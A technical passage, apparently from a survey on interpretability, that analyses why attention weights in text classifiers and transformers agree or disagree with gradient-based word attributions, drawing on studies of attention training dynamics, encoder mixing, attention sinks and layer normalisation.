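The output rises to 0.74, and "superb" overtakes "dull" as the word with the most attention. The logit of "plot" falls slightly because its readout, though positive, is below the average. Kendall's $\tau$ between attention and Jain and Wallace's score, which is $\alpha_t|f_t|$ in this model, rises from 0.6 to 0.8 although no readout has changed.

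If the label were negative, every change would reverse sign and "dull" would gain attention. Across a dataset, "superb" occurs mostly in positive reviews and "dull" mostly in negative ones, so both tend to gain attention. A word with a readout of zero has $y(f_t - f) = -yf$, which is negative in every text that the model classifies correctly, so such words lose attention in both classes. Attention should therefore come to track the absolute value of the readout.

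The other two factors in the update limit how much attention a token gains. A token with hardly any attention gains more only slowly, however large its readout, and the updates shrink once the model classifies a text confidently.

### From logits to word embeddings

The example changed the logits directly, but a model computes its logits from embeddings and a query, and changing an embedding also changes the readout. *Understanding Attention for Text Classification* (Sun and Lu, 2020) works out these effects for a classifier that averages word embeddings without an encoder. A word with embedding $e_t$ has the logit $e_t \cdot V/\lambda$, where $V$ is a trained query vector and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor. Its readout is $e_t \cdot W$, where $W$ is the final layer. Both values are the same in every text, and Sun and Lu call the logit the word's attention score and the readout its polarity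 score.

Two of the three terms in their result follow from the one-layer gradient. In this model it is $\alpha_t[W + (f_t - f)V/\lambda]$, and one training step moves the embedding by $\eta y \beta$ times that vector. The dot product with $V/\lambda$ gives the change in the logit:

$$\Delta a_t = \eta\, y\, \beta\, \alpha_t \left[\frac{V \cdot W}{\lambda} + \frac{\|V\|^2}{\lambda^2}(f_t - f)\right].$$

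The second term is the update from the previous example, rescaled. The first is a side effect of learning the readout. Training moves the embedding of a positive word towards $W$, and if $V$ and $W$ are not perpendicular, this also shifts its logit. Negative words shift the other way. The side effect falls only with $1/\lambda$ while the useful term falls with $1/\lambda^2$, so the side effect dominates when $\lambda$ is large. (The third term comes from the update of $V$ itself. Sun and Lu argue that it starts near zero and may later favour words with strong polarity.)

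The analysis assumes that every word is purely positive, purely negative or neutral, and that the dataset is balanced and symmetric. It follows the signs of the updates near a minimum and doesn't prove where training ends up. It also treats the useful term as roughly zero for neutral words but, as shown above, that term should be negative for them in correctly classified texts. This correction strengthens the conclusion that polar words end up with larger logits.

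Sun and Lu then trained the model with different scaling factors and measured its accuracy in percent:

| $\lambda$ | SST | IMDB | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.3 | 55.5 | 54.8 |
| 10 | 82.2 | 89.2 | 92.8 |
| 100 | 81.2 | 89.3 | 92.8 |
| 10,000 | 79.6 | 89.3 | 92.8 |

At $\lambda = 10$, words strongly associated with either class generally had larger attention logits than neutral words on all three datasets. At $\lambda = 100$ on SST, positive words had smaller logits than both neutral and negative words. Accuracy fell only slightly because the readouts of polar words had become large enough to determine the predicted class. When Sun and Lu added a penalty to keep $V \cdot W$ small, words from both classes again had larger logits than neutral words, even with a large $\lambda$, but accuracy didn't improve significantly.

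The effects on agreement described here are inferred, because the experiments didn't compare attention with gradients. When the scaling factor $\lambda$ is 10, logits and the sizes of the readouts rise together, which raises the agreement $\tau$. At $\lambda = 100$, all the logits are close to zero, so the gradient ranking would mostly follow the readouts and $\tau$ should be low. Two models with almost the same accuracy could therefore differ greatly in agreement because they use different values of $\lambda$.

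### Theorems for one-layer models

Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, prove a version of this for a nearly identical model. A word's attention logit is the dot product of its embedding with the [CLS] embedding $p$, and its readout is the dot product of the same embedding with a fixed vector $v$. Training has two stages.

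All embeddings start out small and random, so attention is almost uniform and the readouts are close to zero. The attention route then contributes very little to the gradient. Wu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the first gradient step adds approximately

$$\frac{\eta_0}{2}\, m_w\, v$$

to the embedding of word $w$. Here $\eta_0$ is the step size, and $m_w$ is the number of times the word occurs in positive texts minus the number in negative texts, divided by the total number of tokens in the dataset. The error shrinks as the embedding dimension grows. The readouts thus learn which words matter before attention does.

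In the second stage, the word embeddings stay frozen and only $p$ changes, by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The analysis makes the strong assumption that each text contains exactly one informative word, meaning one that occurs in only one class, and that every other word occurs equally often in both. $p$ then grows without limit. If its direction settles, attention in each text concentrates on a set of tokens that includes the informative one. The set may also include irrelevant words. Wu and colleagues rule that out only if selecting just the informative words separates the logits by a clearly larger margin than any other selection does.

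As $p$ grows, the gaps between the logits widen, but the readouts stay the same because the embeddings are frozen. By the spread condition, the gradient-norm ranking should then approach the attention ranking, although the theorem is not about attribution scores.

Its requirements are also far from what is used in practice. The step size must be at least $4n^2T^2$ for $n$ texts of $T$ tokens, and the required dimension grows roughly as the sixteenth power of the step size. For ten texts of ten tokens, the step size would have to be at least 40,000 and the dimension more than $10^{89}$.

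The experiments are more informative about real classifiers. Wu and colleagues trained all the parameters on IMDB and Yelp reviews. A word's readout rose with its frequency in positive reviews minus its frequency in negative reviews, and its logit rose with the absolute value of that difference. They removed punctuation, stop words (very common words such as "the") and words that occurred fewer than 50 times, so the result doesn't cover many of the tokens that an ordinary ranking would include.

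Attention can also learn the opposite of what one would want. Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, study artificial texts made of random vectors. Positive texts contain a fixed signal vector in a few tokens at random positions, while negative texts contain only noise. All the parameters start at zero, so every readout is the same and the first gradient step can't change the query. That step turns the final layer partly towards the signal, and the query starts to move in the second step.

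The query's overlap with the signal after these two steps can be calculated exactly in the limit where the number of texts and the dimension grow in proportion. With many texts per dimension, the cosine between query and signal approaches either 1 or −1. At −1, the tokens with the signal get less attention than the noise.

A possible explanation is that, in negative texts, the logit update lowers attention to tokens that the final layer scores highly. That layer already points partly towards the signal, so it gives high scores to noise that happens to resemble the signal, and reducing attention to that noise turns the query away from the signal. Positive texts turn the query towards the signal, but negative texts can have the larger effect if they are in the majority. For the logistic loss, Barnfield and colleagues show that a large enough step for the model's bias prevents this. The bias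 then makes the model predict the negative class by default, which reduces the errors on negative texts and the influence of those texts on the query.

Barnfield and colleagues next train the final layer fully while keeping the query fixed. A query with the wrong sign would therefore keep that sign, and the tokens with the most useful readouts would get the least attention. Their theorem covers two steps from a particular starting point, so it doesn't show how often longer training produces this result.

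### When the pressure fails

A word of the opposite class can lower the agreement within a single text. In the simple models above, "dull" has the same attention logit everywhere, so it keeps a large weight even in a positive review. If the logit depends on context, as it does with a BiLSTM, training can lower the weight of "dull" in positive reviews only. In the five-token example, one update cut its weight from 0.40 to 0.32, while the distance between its readout and the output, which is the other factor in the gradient, grew from 1.44 to 1.74. If this continues, the weight will keep falling as the distance grows.

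The model may also not need selective attention. *Staying True to Your Word* reports that using uniform weights instead of trained ones in BiLSTM classifiers with additive attention lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by only 2.8 points on SST and 2.3 on AG News. The score fell by 10.0 points on IMDB and 21.6 on the anemia notes. It fell to zero on the diabetes notes because very few tokens indicate the positive class.

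This pattern makes sense because averaging over a long text dilutes a few decisive words, so training gains more from selecting them. Barnfield and colleagues show that in their artificial task, with ideal parameters and a fixed number of informative tokens, attention can classify texts of $L$ tokens perfectly if the signal strength grows slightly faster than $\sqrt{2 \log L}$. Plain averaging needs it to grow faster than $\sqrt{L}$. For 1,000 tokens, these expressions are about 3.7 and 32.

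The query's starting values can determine whether attention learns to weight some words more than others. In *Staying True to Your Word*, dot-product attention always converged to uniform weights under the software's default initialisation of the query. Drawing the initial query from a standard normal distribution fixed this. With the default initialisation, ranking words by their nearly identical weights would have produced low agreement with gradient-based scores, for reasons unrelated to the task.

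Another problem is that mixing between words apparently led many vectors at neutral words to give nearly the same prediction as the whole text when the text was confidently classified. The same experiments measured the probability the classifier would give the predicted class if all the attention went to a single vector. Averaged over the vectors, this probability was 0.71 on SST and 0.89 on AG News, whereas neutral words should give about 0.5.

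If every $f_t$ is close to $f$, the update $\alpha_t(f_t - f)$ is close to zero for every token, so training barely shifts attention from one position to another. Mixing would then lower the agreement in two ways, by diluting the attention weight in each word's gradient and by weakening the signal that trains attention. The second effect is an inference from the update formula, but it suggests that making the vectors more distinct should raise the agreement.

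### Making the encoder's vectors less alike

Mohankumar and colleagues tried exactly this. They measure the similarity of the vectors within a text by their conicity, which is the average cosine between each vector and the mean vector:

$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \cos(h_t, \bar h), \qquad \bar h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t.$$

A conicity of 1 means all the vectors point in the same direction. Their "Diversity LSTM" is an ordinary LSTM whose training loss includes conicity as a penalty. Their "Orthogonal LSTM" removes from each new vector the part that points along the mean of the earlier ones. They report correlations with gradients only for the Diversity LSTM.

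The table gives conicity and the mean Pearson correlation between attention and two attribution scores. The value before each slash is for the ordinary LSTM, and the value after it is for the Diversity LSTM.

| Dataset | Conicity | Attention and gradients | Attention and integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.68 / 0.20 | 0.71 / 0.83 | 0.62 / 0.79 |
| IMDB | 0.69 / 0.08 | 0.80 / 0.89 | 0.68 / 0.78 |
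| Yelp | 0.53 / 0.06 | 0.55 / 0.79 | 0.40 / 0.79 |
| Amazon | 0.50 / 0.05 | 0.43 / 0.77 | 0.43 / 0.77 |
| Anemia notes | 0.46 / 0.09 | 0.63 / 0.72 | 0.43 / 0.66 |
| Diabetes notes | 0.61 / 0.08 | 0.65 / 0.76 | 0.55 / 0.69 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.77 / 0.15 | 0.72 / 0.96 | 0.65 / 0.67 |
| Drug reaction tweets | 0.77 / 0.24 | 0.65 / 0.80 | 0.56 / 0.74 |

Both correlations rose on all eight datasets, and accuracy fell by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. (The Amazon correlations are identical for the two scores, so one pair may be a copying error.) Mohankumar and colleagues report an average relative increase of 65% in the correlation with gradients, but that average includes question-answering datasets, one of which rose from 0.16 to 0.70. For the eight text classification datasets, the mean rose about 27%, from 0.64 to 0.82.

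Agreement did not rise on every dataset or by every measure. On SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, attention's correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.51 with gradients and from 0.38 to 0.26 with integrated gradients. Mohankumar and colleagues also calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. For the drug reaction tweets, the divergence between attention and gradients rose from 0.08 to 0.12 even though their correlation improved. On 20 Newsgroups, agreement with gradients became almost perfect, but agreement with integrated gradients hardly changed.

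Conicity measures how similar the vectors are to one another, so a drop in conicity doesn't show that the penalty reduced mixing. An encoder that stored each word's information one position too late could produce very different vectors, and attention would still highlight the wrong words. Two other results suggest that the vectors did become more specific to their own words. Attention correlated more strongly with word-level gradients, and the share of attention on punctuation fell from 28.6% to 3.1% on Yelp and from 34.0% to 13.8% on Amazon.

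Another possibility is that the penalty changed the spread of the attention weights. If attention becomes concentrated on fewer words, a few large values can dominate Pearson's correlation. Mohankumar and colleagues report that shuffling the weights changed the output much more in the new models. This shows that attention mattered more to the prediction, but it is consistent with both possibilities. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* disputes that a higher correlation shows a better explanation.

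### Tying each vector to its word

The methods in *Staying True to Your Word* address the link between vector and word more directly. One of them, called tying, penalises the distance between the encoder's vector and the word's embedding:

$$\frac{\delta}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \|h_t - e_t\|_2^2.$$

The constant $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the two vectors were always identical, the model would just average word embeddings. Another method trains the encoder to predict hidden words as well as the label, which helps it retain information about individual words. Two simpler changes are to add the word embedding to the encoder's vector or to append it.

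With additive attention on IMDB, tying lowered the F1 score from 88.3 to 87.1. Randomly shuffling the attention weights then lowered the score by 43.3 points, compared with 13.4 in the ordinary model. On SST, the drop from shuffling grew from 5.0 to 18.0 points. An estimate of the mutual information between words and vectors, which measures how much one reveals about the other, roughly doubled on both datasets. The average confidence of predictions from a single vector fell from 0.71 to 0.59 on SST and from 0.89 to 0.62 on AG News, so neutral words moved closer to the decision boundary.

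Appending the embedding barely changed the effect of shuffling on SST and IMDB. Apparently, making a word's own information available at its position isn't enough if the classifier can still use the mixed information there.

None of these tests compares attention with gradients. Tying should raise $\tau$, because it acts on the mixing and makes readouts more distinct, but it may not. The penalty brings the vectors close to the embeddings on the training texts, but the gradient depends on how the vectors change when an embedding moves slightly. An encoder could satisfy the penalty fairly well and still let each word influence its neighbours' vectors.

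A preliminary test with deeper LSTMs gives another reason for caution. On IMDB, shuffling the ordinary model's attention weights lowered its score by 13.4 points with one layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. With tying, the drops were 43.3, 41.1 and 21.3 points. The regularised model remained much more sensitive to its attention weights at every depth, though less so with three layers than with one or two.

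*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) applied both tying and the conicity penalty to a recurrent classifier with attention and to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Both penalties consistently and significantly raised the agreement between attribution methods, with little loss in classification performance. This result supports the idea that entangled vectors contribute to disagreement, but it concerns agreement among attribution methods, which could rise without attention agreeing better with any of them.

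The study also found, unexpectedly, that the methods agreed least on texts that were easy to learn. *Staying True to Your Word* may help explain this, because it observed that neutral words seemed to take on the prediction of the whole text mainly when the model was confident. If the model is also confident on easy texts, the evidence in those texts may be spread over many vectors, and different methods could divide the credit among them differently.

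### Sparse attention

Making attention sparse changes the spread of the weights, but the encoder can still mix words. Meister and colleagues found that sparse attention agreed almost perfectly with the encoder's vectors but much less with the words. Sparse attention also left the mixing nearly unchanged. On a scale where 1 means that all words influence a vector equally, the BiLSTM average went from 0.71 to 0.72 on IMDB, from 0.75 to 0.68 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.93 to 0.91 on SST.

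Meister and colleagues trained models with sparsegen, a variant of sparsemax with adjustable sparsity, across a range of settings. On IMDB, the correlation between attention and word importance fell as attention became sparser. They suggest that sparsity may cause the model to spread information over different vectors.

Part of the fall may come from the way they measured it. Their version of Kendall's $\tau$ corrects for ties, but it can't reach 1 if only one of the two rankings has them. Suppose 20 of the 179 words in a review have non-zero attention. The other 159 are tied, and those ties make up 79% of all pairs. If every word has a different gradient score, the highest possible value is

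$$\sqrt{1 - 0.79} \approx 0.46,$$

even when attention and the gradient agree on every pair that attention can order. Fewer non-zero weights lower this ceiling further. The encoder's vectors don't have the problem, because a vector with zero attention also has a gradient of zero with respect to the output, so both rankings contain the same ties.

Another of their results is hard to interpret. They report a strong negative correlation between the sparsity setting and the entropy of the words' importance scores (−0.935 for the BiLSTM on IMDB, for example) and conclude that importance becomes more dispersed as attention becomes sparser. But they define a higher setting as sparser attention, so a negative correlation should mean that importance becomes less dispersed. The evidence that sparsity doesn't remove mixing is therefore stronger than the evidence that it worsens agreement.

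*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) uses sparse attention for a different purpose, to make a model's computation easier to trace. It makes the attention of already trained transformers sparse while preserving their original loss, so that the computation for a task concentrates in a few heads and connections. According to the paper, such sparse circuits should not be treated as complete explanations of a model's behaviour. A short list of active connections also doesn't show how much each input word matters, because the vectors passing through them may already combine information from many words.

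## What additional transformer layers do to the link

In a one-layer attention classifier, each head's attention weight on a word multiplies that head's entire gradient for the word. With a second layer, the attention weight appears in only part of the word's gradient. Lopardo and colleagues caution that the correlation resulting from the one-layer structure may not hold in deeper models, and add that approximation errors may accumulate and grow from layer to layer. However, their gradient formula is exact, so it contains no error that could accumulate.

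### Four routes through two layers

Leave out the feed-forward networks and layer normalisation for now, and stack the vectors of all tokens into one long vector $H$. Because of the residual connection, layer $\ell$ turns $H$ into $H + A_\ell(H)$, where $A_\ell$ is the attention output. If $J_\ell$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $A_\ell$, the chain rule gives the derivative of two layers:

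$$(I + J_2)(I + J_1) = I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2J_1.$$

Each term is a path by which a small change in a word's embedding can reach the final [CLS] vector, the only vector the classifier uses to make its prediction.

| Route | What happens to a change at token $t$ | Attention weights involved |
|---|---|---|
| $I$ | It stays at position $t$, which the classifier doesn't read | None |
| $J_1$ | The first layer brings it to [CLS], where it stays | First-layer weight from [CLS] to $t$ |
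| $J_2$ | It stays at $t$ through the first layer, and the last layer brings it to [CLS] | Last-layer weight from [CLS] to $t$ |
| $J_2J_1$ | The first layer brings it to some position $s$, and the last layer brings it from $s$ to [CLS] | First-layer weight from $s$ to $t$, times last-layer weight from [CLS] to $s$ |

The route $J_2J_1$ is a sum over all positions $s$, and the last layer's weight on $t$ appears in it only when $s = t$. (Changes to the queries add terms that lack one of the two weights. For example, changing a word's embedding changes its query, and therefore what its position collects from other words in the first layer.)

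For one head per layer and any token except [CLS], the gradient is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t^{(2)} \big(I + J_{1,tt}\big)^\top g_t \;+\; \text{terms without } \alpha_t^{(2)}.$$

Here $\alpha_t^{(2)}$ is the last layer's attention weight on $t$, $J_{1,tt}$ is the part of $J_1$ that links position $t$ to itself, and $g_t$ is the other factor from the one-layer formula, computed from the first layer's vectors. Because of the remaining terms, a word that gets no attention in the last layer can still have a large gradient.

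A made-up text with the tokens [CLS], "film" and "superb" illustrates this. Suppose the attention weights are fixed and each attention layer only averages the vectors it receives.

| Attention from | To [CLS] | To "film" | To "superb" |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS], first layer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| "film", first layer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| "superb", first layer | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| [CLS], last layer | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

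The next table gives the amount of each word's embedding that reaches the final [CLS] vector.

| Route | "film" | "superb" |
|---|---|---|
| $J_1$ | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| $J_2$ | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| $J_2J_1$ | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| Total | 0.94 | 1.65 |

The last layer gives "film" twice as much attention as "superb", but the final vector contains far more of "superb" than of "film". Most of the 0.75 on the route $J_2J_1$ comes through the position of "film", where most of the context added by the first layer came from "superb".

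Lopardo and colleagues say their analysis can easily include residual connections because these are linear. With one layer, a residual connection adds nothing to a word's gradient. With two layers, it creates the route $J_2$, which links the last layer's weight to the word at the same position. Without residual connections, only $J_2J_1$ would remain, and the weight of 0.6 on "film" would multiply only the 0.1 that "film" gave itself in the first layer. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found in *What Does BERT Look At?* that most heads in BERT put little attention on the current token, so such small values are realistic.

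### How the number of routes grows

Each additional layer doubles the number of routes, because a change can pass through the layer's attention or skip it. With $L$ layers there are $2^L$ routes, or 4,096 for the 12 layers of BERT. Half of them use the last layer's attention, but only one uses no other layer's attention. Counting each layer's 12 heads separately gives 13 choices per layer, one for each head and one for skipping, and therefore $13^{12}$, or about 23 trillion, routes. *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) expands a network's output into paths through its heads in the same way, and notes that their number grows exponentially with depth.

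Counting routes doesn't show how much each one carries. If each attention layer adds a fifth as much as the residual connection passes on, again with fixed weights and plain averaging, then in a 12-layer model about 19% of what passes through any attention layer passes through the last one, and 2.5% passes through only the last one. If attention adds as much as the residual connection, these shares are 50% and 0.02%. In both cases, a heatmap of the last layer leaves out most of what the gradient includes.

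Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, use a similar sum to bound the gradient. They study language models in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. They add a constant to the attention weight of each step that stays at the same position, multiply the weights along each path, and sum over all paths. The sensitivity of one token's final vector to another token's input vector is at most this sum times $C^L$, where $C$ is the most any layer can amplify a small change.

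The bound is only an upper limit, so large attention weights along a path don't guarantee a large gradient. It is also loose, since with $C = 2$ the factor for 12 layers is 4,096. The derivation doesn't differentiate the softmax, so the bound describes the detached gradient better than the full one.

### Vectors that blend many words

In later layers, attention weights apply to vectors that already contain information from other positions. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much of the original token each vector retains. They ran 408 short texts through pretrained BERT and trained a linear map from the hidden vectors back to the embeddings of their input tokens. Among the embeddings in the same text, the one nearest to the map's output was the correct one for 93% of tokens, even in the last layer.

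That sounds like good news for attention heatmaps, but recovering a token requires only a distinctive trace of it in the vector. Brunner and colleagues therefore also measured each input token's share of the influence on a hidden vector $h_s$:

$$c_{ts} = \frac{\|\partial h_s / \partial e_t\|_2}{\sum_k \|\partial h_s / \partial e_k\|_2}.$$

| Layer | Median share of the token at the same position | Vectors on which another token has more influence |
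|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

These shares matter more than the 93% for comparing attention with gradients, because they come from the same derivatives that carry a gradient from a hidden vector back to a word. A share of 10.7% is close to the one in the earlier example of a 100-word text, where mixing reduced a tenfold difference in attention to a 1.9-fold difference.

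That example assumed the rest of each vector comes equally from all words. In BERT, the nearest neighbours contribute the most at every depth, though distant words gain influence in later layers. So a high weight in a late layer is better evidence about a stretch of text than about a single word. The norms in the formula also don't measure direction, so influences that cancel in the final prediction still count towards the shares.

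### The length and direction of value vectors

Even within a single layer, a token's contribution depends on more than its attention weight. Kobayashi and colleagues measure the contribution of token $t$ to position $s$ as $\alpha_{st}\|\tilde v_t\|$, where $\alpha_{st}$ is the attention weight and $\tilde v_t$ is the token's value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.5 contributes 0.3, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 4 contributes 0.8. In the BERT head where vector lengths varied most, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so a token with one-thirteenth of another's attention weight could still contribute more.

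They also tested the measure on a German-to-English translation model, using translations in which people had marked the corresponding words. Weighted lengths recovered these word pairs more accurately than attention weights did. This is useful independent evidence because the reference came from people, not another attribution method.

Length leaves out direction, and two long vectors can cancel. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, include both by projecting each weighted vector onto the layer's output $o_s$:

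$$c_{st} = \alpha_{st}\, \frac{\|\tilde v_t\|}{\|o_s\|}\, \cos(o_s, \tilde v_t).$$

These scores add up to 1 over all tokens and heads, and a negative score means the token opposes the output. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Cirone measured how much of the variance in the scores each factor, or product of factors, explains.

| Factors | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|
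| Attention weight | 8% | 45% |
| Attention weight × length | 16% | 58% |
| Attention weight × cosine | 61% | 83% |
| Length × cosine | 73% | 2% |

For ordinary tokens, direction adds much more than length. In tests that removed tokens in order of importance, contribution weights best identified the tokens the model's predictions depended on, and plain attention weights did worst. But each score measures a contribution to one layer's output, so it doesn't show whether that contribution persists through the later layers and affects the label.

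Adding length and direction doesn't bring attention closer to every gradient score. In the one-layer model, detached gradient times embedding is $\alpha_t f_t$, which is zero if the value vector is zero. The L2 norm of the full gradient is $\alpha_t\|u + (f_t - f)r\|_2$, which can be large even then because it measures the effect of changing the embedding. Weighted lengths should therefore match gradient times embedding better than they match the norm.

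### Special tokens that absorb attention

The tokens that receive the most attention often have short value vectors. Clark and colleagues ran about 1,000 Wikipedia segments through pretrained BERT and found that over half the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to [SEP], the token that marks the end of a passage. [SEP] occurs twice in a segment of up to 128 tokens, so uniform attention would give it about 1/64 of the total.

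Clark and colleagues suspected that heads attend to [SEP] when their function doesn't apply to the current word. In one head, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Another possible reason is that [SEP] collects information about the whole passage for other heads to use, but [SEP] gives more than 90% of its attention to the [SEP] tokens, so it doesn't collect much.

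"What Does BERT Look At?" differentiates BERT's word-prediction loss with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 onward, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the derivatives for attention to [SEP] are very small. The paper concludes that attending more or less to [SEP] hardly changes BERT's outputs.

This gradient is taken with respect to an attention weight, while the token attributions discussed so far use the derivative with respect to an embedding. In the one-layer formula $f = \sum_t \alpha_t f_t$, the derivative with respect to $\alpha_t$ is the readout $f_t$. The result suggests that [SEP] has a readout near zero, which fits Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that its vectors are short where the attention weights on it are large.

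Attention to [SEP] can still affect the output, because it controls how strongly the head's other tokens count. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to [SEP], which has a readout of 0, and the other tokens have an average readout of 1. The output is 0.4, and its derivative with respect to the [SEP] weight is zero. But attention weights must sum to 1, so lowering the [SEP] weight to 50% gives the other tokens more attention and raises the output to 0.5.

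Brunner and colleagues approach the same problem with linear algebra. BERT's value vectors have 64 numbers per head, so in a text of more than 65 tokens, infinitely many sets of attention weights give the same head output. Brunner and colleagues remove the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and call the rest effective attention. Effective attention lacks the peak at [SEP] that BERT's raw attention shows in the middle layers. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that this analysis largely ignored how the size of the key vectors limits the weights a head can produce.

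Effective attention does not necessarily agree better with gradients than the original attention weights do. The value route in the gradient is $\alpha_t u$, which uses the original weight. Two sets of weights can give the same output but different gradients, because a change in an embedding can affect the output differently under each set.

Special tokens also dominate attention in trained classifiers. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) reports that some heads put more weight on nouns or negation words after fine-tuning, but these weights were negligible next to those on [CLS] and [SEP].

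A classification heatmap normally uses only the attention from [CLS], which can differ from the average over all positions. Clark and colleagues found that [CLS] attention in the last layer of pretrained BERT had an entropy of 3.89 nats, equivalent to equal attention over about 49 tokens. If a classifier keeps such broad attention, its attention ranking should agree poorly with the gradient ranking, as in any near-uniform head.

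### Attention sinks in language models

Researchers now use the term "attention sinks" for tokens that attract a lot of attention despite having little meaning. In recent language models the sink is usually the first token. According to Barbero and colleagues, 80% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B form strong sinks, defined as an average attention weight of at least 0.3 on the first token. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) finds that, in five models from three families, the sink's value vector is typically 3 to 10 times shorter than others in the same head.

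Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks prevent excessive mixing of information between tokens. They changed a single word in the input to the language model Gemma 7B, for instance "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. The change spread much more when they removed the special first token. Sinks may therefore lower agreement by giving high weights to a token with little content, but also raise it by helping vectors in later layers stay closer to their own words. The second effect is an inference, because the experiment didn't compare attention with gradient scores.

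Cunningham and Cirone show that a sink's short value vector matters too. It tends to point slightly away from other tokens' value vectors, with a cosine of about −0.2. As they shrank the sink's vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's predictions steadily worsened. They suggest that the sink cancels noise from the many small weights on other tokens.

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), however, reports that when heads in deeper layers were removed one at a time, those with more attention on the first token mattered less to accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The two results are compatible, since a model can do without one such head and still depend on its sinks as a whole. Both come from language models, so they are only indirect evidence about BERT-style classifiers.

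### Feed-forward networks and layer normalisation

A feed-forward network processes each position separately, but it multiplies the gradient there by a matrix, $I + F_s$. Because the network is nonlinear, this matrix depends on the vector at that position, so two words with the same attention weight can have their gradients stretched or turned differently.

The effect of a feed-forward network depends on whether it comes before or after the last attention layer. After that layer, only the feed-forward network at [CLS] affects the label. It changes the gradient that reaches the attention output, but that gradient is the same for every word, so the last layer's attention weight is still a factor in the gradient along its direct route. Feed-forward networks in earlier layers act before the final weighted average, so each word's gradient is multiplied by its own matrix.

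Layer normalisation rescales the gradient at each position too. If a vector $h$ has $d$ coordinates with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $n$ is its normalised version, then, ignoring the small constant that prevents division by zero,

$$\frac{\partial n}{\partial h} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(I - \frac{\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top}{d} - \frac{n n^\top}{d}\Big).$$

In the gradient of layer normalisation, the factor $1/\sigma$ makes a change of a given size have less effect on a vector of larger magnitude. The other terms remove changes that would only shift all the coordinates equally or stretch the vector. The attention weights don't include these effects because the model computes them from vectors it has already normalised.

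Layer normalisation can greatly reduce the effect of changes to the vector of an attention sink, such as the first token. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that in ordinary GPT-2 models, the length of the first token's vector grows from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3. After that, a change of the same size in this vector has roughly a seventh of the effect once the vector is normalised. Versions of the models without layer normalisation don't show this pattern of lengths, though their attention may keep some bias towards the first position.

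An ordinary token can also become a sink partway through a model. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes tokens that behave normally up to layer 22. Their hidden vectors then become extremely long and their value vectors unusually short, like those of the first token. Attention to such a token can mean quite different things before and after that layer. These secondary sinks are absent or very weak in small base models, so they may be rare in ordinary classifiers.

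### When gradient times embedding fails to add up

Low agreement can also come from the gradient score. In one attention layer, gradient times embedding fails to add up to the output because of the covariances between logits and readouts. In a full transformer, Ali and colleagues found that layer normalisation causes an even larger failure. If $x$ is its input, $y$ its output and $\epsilon$ the small constant in the denominator, then

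$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \Big(1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(x)}{\epsilon + \operatorname{Var}(x)}\Big) \sum_i y_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_i}.$$

With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.00001$, only about a hundred-thousandth of the total remains. The left side measures how the output responds when the whole input is scaled, and normalisation undoes that scaling, so the scores almost cancel even if the input strongly affects the prediction.

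Ali and colleagues write the mean and variance as running over tokens, whereas standard layer normalisation uses the coordinates of one token's vector. The same argument works for standard layer normalisation and has a stronger consequence there. If a model normalises each embedding before using it, as BERT does, gradient times embedding is almost zero for every token. The embedding here is the sum of the word and position vectors, and multiplying the gradient by the word's stored vector alone can still give a useful score.

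The failure also appears in a trained transformer that classified images of digits, where the sum of the scores was almost anticorrelated with the output. To fix this, Ali and colleagues treat both the attention weights and the normalisation's denominator as constants when computing the gradient. The sum then follows the output much more closely, and the small remaining differences probably come from biases.

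They also tested whether the new scores identify important words better. The earlier test restores words from the highest score down, and a larger area under the curve is better. A second test replaces words with a placeholder, starting with the smallest absolute scores, and measures the squared change in the output, so a smaller area is better.

| Held constant | Restoring, SST-2 | Restoring, IMDB | Replacing, SST-2 | Replacing, IMDB |
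|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.847 | 0.920 | 2.10 | 0.87 |
| Attention weights | 0.855 | 0.911 | 2.02 | 0.77 |
| Normalisation | 0.907 | 0.935 | 1.78 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.939 | 1.56 | 0.65 |

Most of the improvement comes from layer normalisation. A comparison that uses ordinary gradient times embedding in a transformer may therefore find low agreement with attention weights partly because that score identifies important words poorly.

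Holding these terms constant doesn't restore the one-layer relation, because the corrected gradient still sums the contributions from all paths through the network, and the last layer's attention weight on a word multiplies only some of them.

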